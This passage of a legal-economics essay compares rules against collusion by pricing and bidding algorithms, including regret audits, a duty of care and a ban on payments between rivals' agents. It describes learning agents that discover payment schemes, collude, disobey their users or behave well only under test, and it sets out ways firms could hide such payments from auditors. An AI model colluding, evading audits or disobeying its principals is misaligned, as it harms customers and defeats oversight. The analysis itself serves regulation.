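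Schwartz calls a pricing program gullible if it follows a rival's price without checking whether a lower one would earn more. A slightly cleverer program can lead it to raise its price. He argues that neither the Sherman Act nor Section 5 deals well with gullible programs, because their users usually do not intend this result. He instead proposes a duty of care that would require anyone using a pricing algorithm to take reasonable steps to ensure that it does not follow rivals to excessive prices. His analogy is to software so insecure that any hacker can take it over.

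A plaintiff would not have to prove an agreement, intent or knowledge. Schwartz thinks the duty would probably need new legislation and prefers that the FTC enforce it. The agency could act against the marketplaces and vendors that supply the programs instead of suing thousands of small shops.

Under his simplest test, an algorithm fails if it reacts to competitors but cannot respond to deadweight loss, the value lost when a high price drives away customers who would have paid more than the product costs to supply. The booksellers' programs fail, but a no-regret agent should pass because it tries lower prices and records what they earn.

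But a rival can bribe an agent that responds to profit, which was impossible with the booksellers' programs because they ignored it. The duty would have to be extended to cover payments, and one simple addition would solve most of the problem: *a user must keep competitors' payments for prices or bids out of the payoff from which its agent learns.* If the second seller's agent records only what it earns from customers, it will learn to charge the low price however much the first seller pays, and the first seller will soon stop paying.

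Schwartz does not propose this addition, but it would protect customers even when the paid firm does not know what is happening. It would also be easier to apply than his test, which he admits has an unclear boundary for trained algorithms.

He also considers the objections that small firms might give up useful software, or that they might all turn to the same few vendors, which would make coordination through a vendor more likely. He answers that most small sellers already use whatever software their marketplace provides, so the marketplaces would bear most of the burden and the software market is already centralized.

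A more serious difficulty for payments is that the duty falls on the wrong firm. The first seller planned the scheme but has not breached the duty, because its own agent was never manipulated, while the second seller is liable for having been bribed without knowing it. The duty would need to be combined with a rule that covers the payer.

### Auditing the results

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes testing the prices instead of asking who agreed to what. For each round, each seller's program would log the price it charged, how much it sold, and how likely it had been to choose each possible price. An auditor would use the log to estimate the seller's calibrated regret, also called swap regret.

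The calculation starts with all the days on which a station charged $3.40. It finds how much more the station would have earned by charging some other price on those days, with its rival's prices unchanged, and then does the same for every other price the station used. The station fails if any such switch would have earned it much more. Otherwise, it was responding well to its market and passes.

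Negligible calibrated regret is a stricter requirement than the ordinary no-regret property, which compares an agent only with the best single price over the whole period. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads a no-regret agent to excessive prices and both sellers still satisfy the no-regret property. Two sellers cannot both have negligible calibrated regret while they keep prices too high.

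A seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and programs that meet it already exist. The 2025 paper therefore describes the audit as a per se rule, meaning that failing it would itself be the violation, even without an agreement. The 2024 paper also explains why logs are better evidence than source code or laboratory tests. Source code is expensive to review, may contain trade secrets, and is a poor guide to how a neural network will behave. A program might also behave well only during a laboratory test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

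The audit does not count money from a rival, because its formula for a seller's payoff is the margin on each sale times the number of sales. The next table applies that approach to the running examples and extends it from prices to bids. It shows how much each firm could have gained per round by switching to its best single alternative.

| Arrangement | Payer could have gained | Recipient could have gained |
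|---|---|---|
| One seller pays the other for a high price | 0 | 2 |
| Both sellers pay for high prices | 2 | 2 |
| First-price auction, 0.25 for a bid of zero | 0 | about 0.19 |
| Second-price auction, 0.01 for a bid of zero | 0 | 0 |

When both sellers pay, both fail the audit, even if the auditor never finds the payments. If only one pays, the recipient fails and the payer, which arranged the scheme, passes. The audit does even worse in the second-price auction, where nobody fails although the auctioneer loses all its revenue. The weaker bidder could not have won at a profit, so its bid of zero looks sensible.

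If the auditor counted the payments as income, even the two sellers who pay each other would pass the audit, since the high price would earn them more. Rules that approve an agent by its design have the same weakness. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that learning agents cannot collude if they avoid dominated actions, meaning actions that earn less than some alternative whatever the rivals do. For the two sellers, the high price is dominated without payments, but a payment of $2.10 makes the low price dominated instead, so an agent that reliably avoids dominated actions will accept the payment and charge the high price.

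A seller can also pass the audit by appearing to have high costs. Suppose the stations change their prices in five-cent steps. A station that pays $3.00 a gallon and charges $3.40 would make $270 a day more by cutting to $3.35 if its rival kept its price the same. If its fuel cost $3.30, the cut would gain it nothing. An auditor who accepts $3.30 as a plausible cost has to pass the station. For such cases, Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating which costs are reasonable, an inquiry they compare to the rule of reason.

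The amount of data is another problem. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a reliable test needs a number of rounds that grows in proportion to

(k·p / (a·r))² · log(k/δ),

where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest price, a the smallest probability with which the program tries any price, r the regret the law allows, and δ the chance of a wrong result. Take ten prices, each tried at least 5% of the time, an allowance of a tenth of the highest price, and a 5% chance of error. Leaving aside a constant factor, the test needs about 21 million rounds. An advertising platform with a million auctions an hour would have them within a day. A petrol station that reset its price every hour would need more than 2,000 years.

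Even with unlimited data, the audit would outlaw much of what antitrust law now allows. It estimates what a lower price would have earned by assuming that the rival's prices would have stayed the same. So the two owners who reached $3.40 by watching each other's signs, with no payments and no agreement, would fail. In effect, the law would require each owner to ignore how the other will react, which Turner thought no court should order. Hartline and colleagues can answer that a program, unlike a person, can obey such an order. Still, a legislature that adopted the audit would end the tolerance of tacit collusion for anyone who uses software to set prices, and it should do so openly, not as a by-product of dealing with payments.

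### A ban on the transfers

A legislature could also regulate the transfers directly, by banning them between competitors' agents or requiring their disclosure. No author discussed here proposes either measure. Kolumbus and colleagues say regulators will have to deal with the financial autonomy of learning agents, but they do not draft a rule.

A ban might read: *no firm may let its pricing or bidding agent pay a competitor, promise to pay one, or accept payment from one, if the amount depends on either firm's prices, bids or sales.* It would need an exception for goods and services bought on terms that a customer who was not a competitor would accept. It would also need to allow payments that depend on something other than prices, bids or sales, like the one at the loading bay. An enforcer would have to prove that the firms compete, that one paid or promised to pay the other, and that the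 amount depended on competition between them, but not that anybody knew about the payment.

Because a firm could be liable without knowing about the payments, the penalties should be mild at first. A firm whose agent had learned to pay without its knowledge might have to stop the payments and give up what it gained from them. Fines could apply only to firms that knew about the payments or refused to look for them, and prison sentences would still be possible only under Section 1.

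A ban on transfers avoids a problem with broader rules. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, study laws and proposals that would cut off all communication between algorithms, including what they learn from each other's behavior. They prove that in some games a broad class of capable learning agents cannot avoid generating valuable information as they play, so a law against all such information would prohibit them from learning. They recommend tests based on data from actual use, safe harbors for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared vendors. A ban on transfers does not restrict market information, and an agent can find a competitive price without payments from its rival.

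A lighter alternative would be to require firms to disclose transfers to competitors' agents and the rules that trigger them. Firms should report these to an authority in confidence, because publishing them could help rivals check that everyone was keeping to the scheme. Senator Amy Klobuchar's 2024 bill would have required companies to disclose how they use pricing algorithms, and would have presumed an agreement when competitors shared private data through one. A new version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025. The presumption would not cover two petrol stations that pay each other according to the prices on their signs, because those prices are public.

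The hard part of a ban is deciding who is a competitor and what is a purchase. An agent may buy data from hundreds of wallets without knowing who owns them, and a big retailer may sell computing services to shops it competes with. Firms would face compliance costs, and some would stop their agents from buying anything from unknown sellers. But very little ordinary trade requires a payment that rises when the recipient charges its own customers more, so a narrow ban seems the best of the new rules, with per se liability under Section 1 for firms that knowingly take part.

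### Finding the payments

A payment leaves a record of its date, its amount and the two accounts, whereas station owners who collude by watching each other's signs leave no evidence except their prices. Suppose a station charged the high price on 60 of 90 days, and its rival paid it on 58 of those days and on one other day. If the payments had nothing to do with the price, about 39 of the 59 would have fallen on high-price days.

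The pattern is not conclusive, because on busy weekends a station may both charge more and sell its rival more of some service. An investigator would have to compare days with similar demand.

Firms could hide the payments by sending them through a third party. For example, a software vendor could charge one station $2.10 more on each day its rival priced high and charge the rival $2.10 less, so neither station would pay the other directly. To detect this, an investigator would have to compare each customer's fees with its competitors' prices, which nobody would normally think to do.

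Ordinary trade can hide payments even better. Each petrol station could license a pricing program to the other for 20 cents per gallon sold. Fuel still costs $3.00 a gallon, but the royalty raises each station's cost of selling it to $3.20. If each still adds ten cents, both charge $3.30. Each sells about 933 gallons a day and owes the other $187 in royalties. These debts cancel, so each station makes $280 a day instead of $100. The contracts look like software licenses, and a bank statement that shows only net transfers would list no payments between the stations.

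Payments that cancel are not always suspicious. If two firms owe each other the same amount whatever either charges, the payments don't affect either firm's incentive to cut its price. The two sellers' payments of $2.10 cancel only while both prices are high, so an investigator who sees a balance of zero should ask what each firm would have owed if it had cut its price.

Some promised payments are made only while the agents are still learning. Kolumbus and colleagues show that if an outcome is already stable, meaning no player would gain by being the only one to deviate, a user can steer the agents there at an average cost that approaches zero. The records from the first days may therefore be the only useful ones, and a firm that deletes its logs every month will have lost them.

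A useful log would record the price or bid in each round, every transfer along with the other party and the rule that produced it, and the payoff figure the agent learned from, with sales and transfers listed separately. An expert could then train two copies of the agent in the same simulated market, one with the transfers and one without. If the first settled on the high price and the second on the low one, the transfers would have caused the difference.

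Testing a pricing program after it has stopped learning is less informative. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes an audit in which the auditor freezes the firms' programs and queries them to map which prices lead to which. On programs trained by a common trial-and-error method, features of the map associated with reward and punishment closely tracked a standard profit-based measure of collusion. But paid agents may not use punishments. Two paid agents that always choose a high price produce a map of the same shape as two competitive agents that always choose a low one, because in both maps every path leads straight to a single point. The auditor therefore has to let the agents keep learning, first with the payments on and then with them off.

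### The rules applied

The last table assumes that an enforcer can prove the facts of each case. "Duty of care" includes the requirement to keep rivals' payments for restraint out of an agent's payoff. In the netted case, two users knowingly adopt matching policies and settle only the balance, which is zero, so no money moves while both prices stay high. In the supply case, the owner sells fuel to the station across the road at a fixed wholesale price. She could wrongly fail the audit, because she keeps her pump price slightly higher to protect her wholesale profit and the audit counts only her own retail sales. To avoid this error, an auditor would have to decide which payments between rivals are genuine, as a court would.

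| Case | Per se rule | Rule of reason | Section 5 | Duty of care | Regret audit | Ban on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users write policies | Both liable | Both liable if competition suffers | Both liable | Both liable | Both fail in the pricing example | Both liable |
| One user writes a policy | Liable only once the recipient knows | Same, with proof of harm | Payer liable | Recipient liable | Recipient fails, except in a second-price auction | Both liable, with a mild penalty for an unknowing recipient |
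| The agents discover payments | Liable only once both users know | Same, with proof of harm | Uncertain | Both liable | Agents paid for high prices fail | Both must stop and give up the gain |
| An agent disobeys | Depends on whether it counts as an employee or a tool | Same, with proof of harm | Uncertain | Recipient liable; payer's breach depends on its safeguards | Recipient fails | Both must stop and give up the gain |
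| Reciprocal payments netted to zero | Both liable, if someone finds the rule | Same, with proof of harm | Both liable, if someone finds the rule | Both liable, if someone finds the rule | Both fail, even if nobody finds the rule | Both liable, if someone finds the rule |
| Genuine supply payment | Lawful | Lawful unless it does more harm than good | Lawful | No breach | Supplier may wrongly fail | Exempt |
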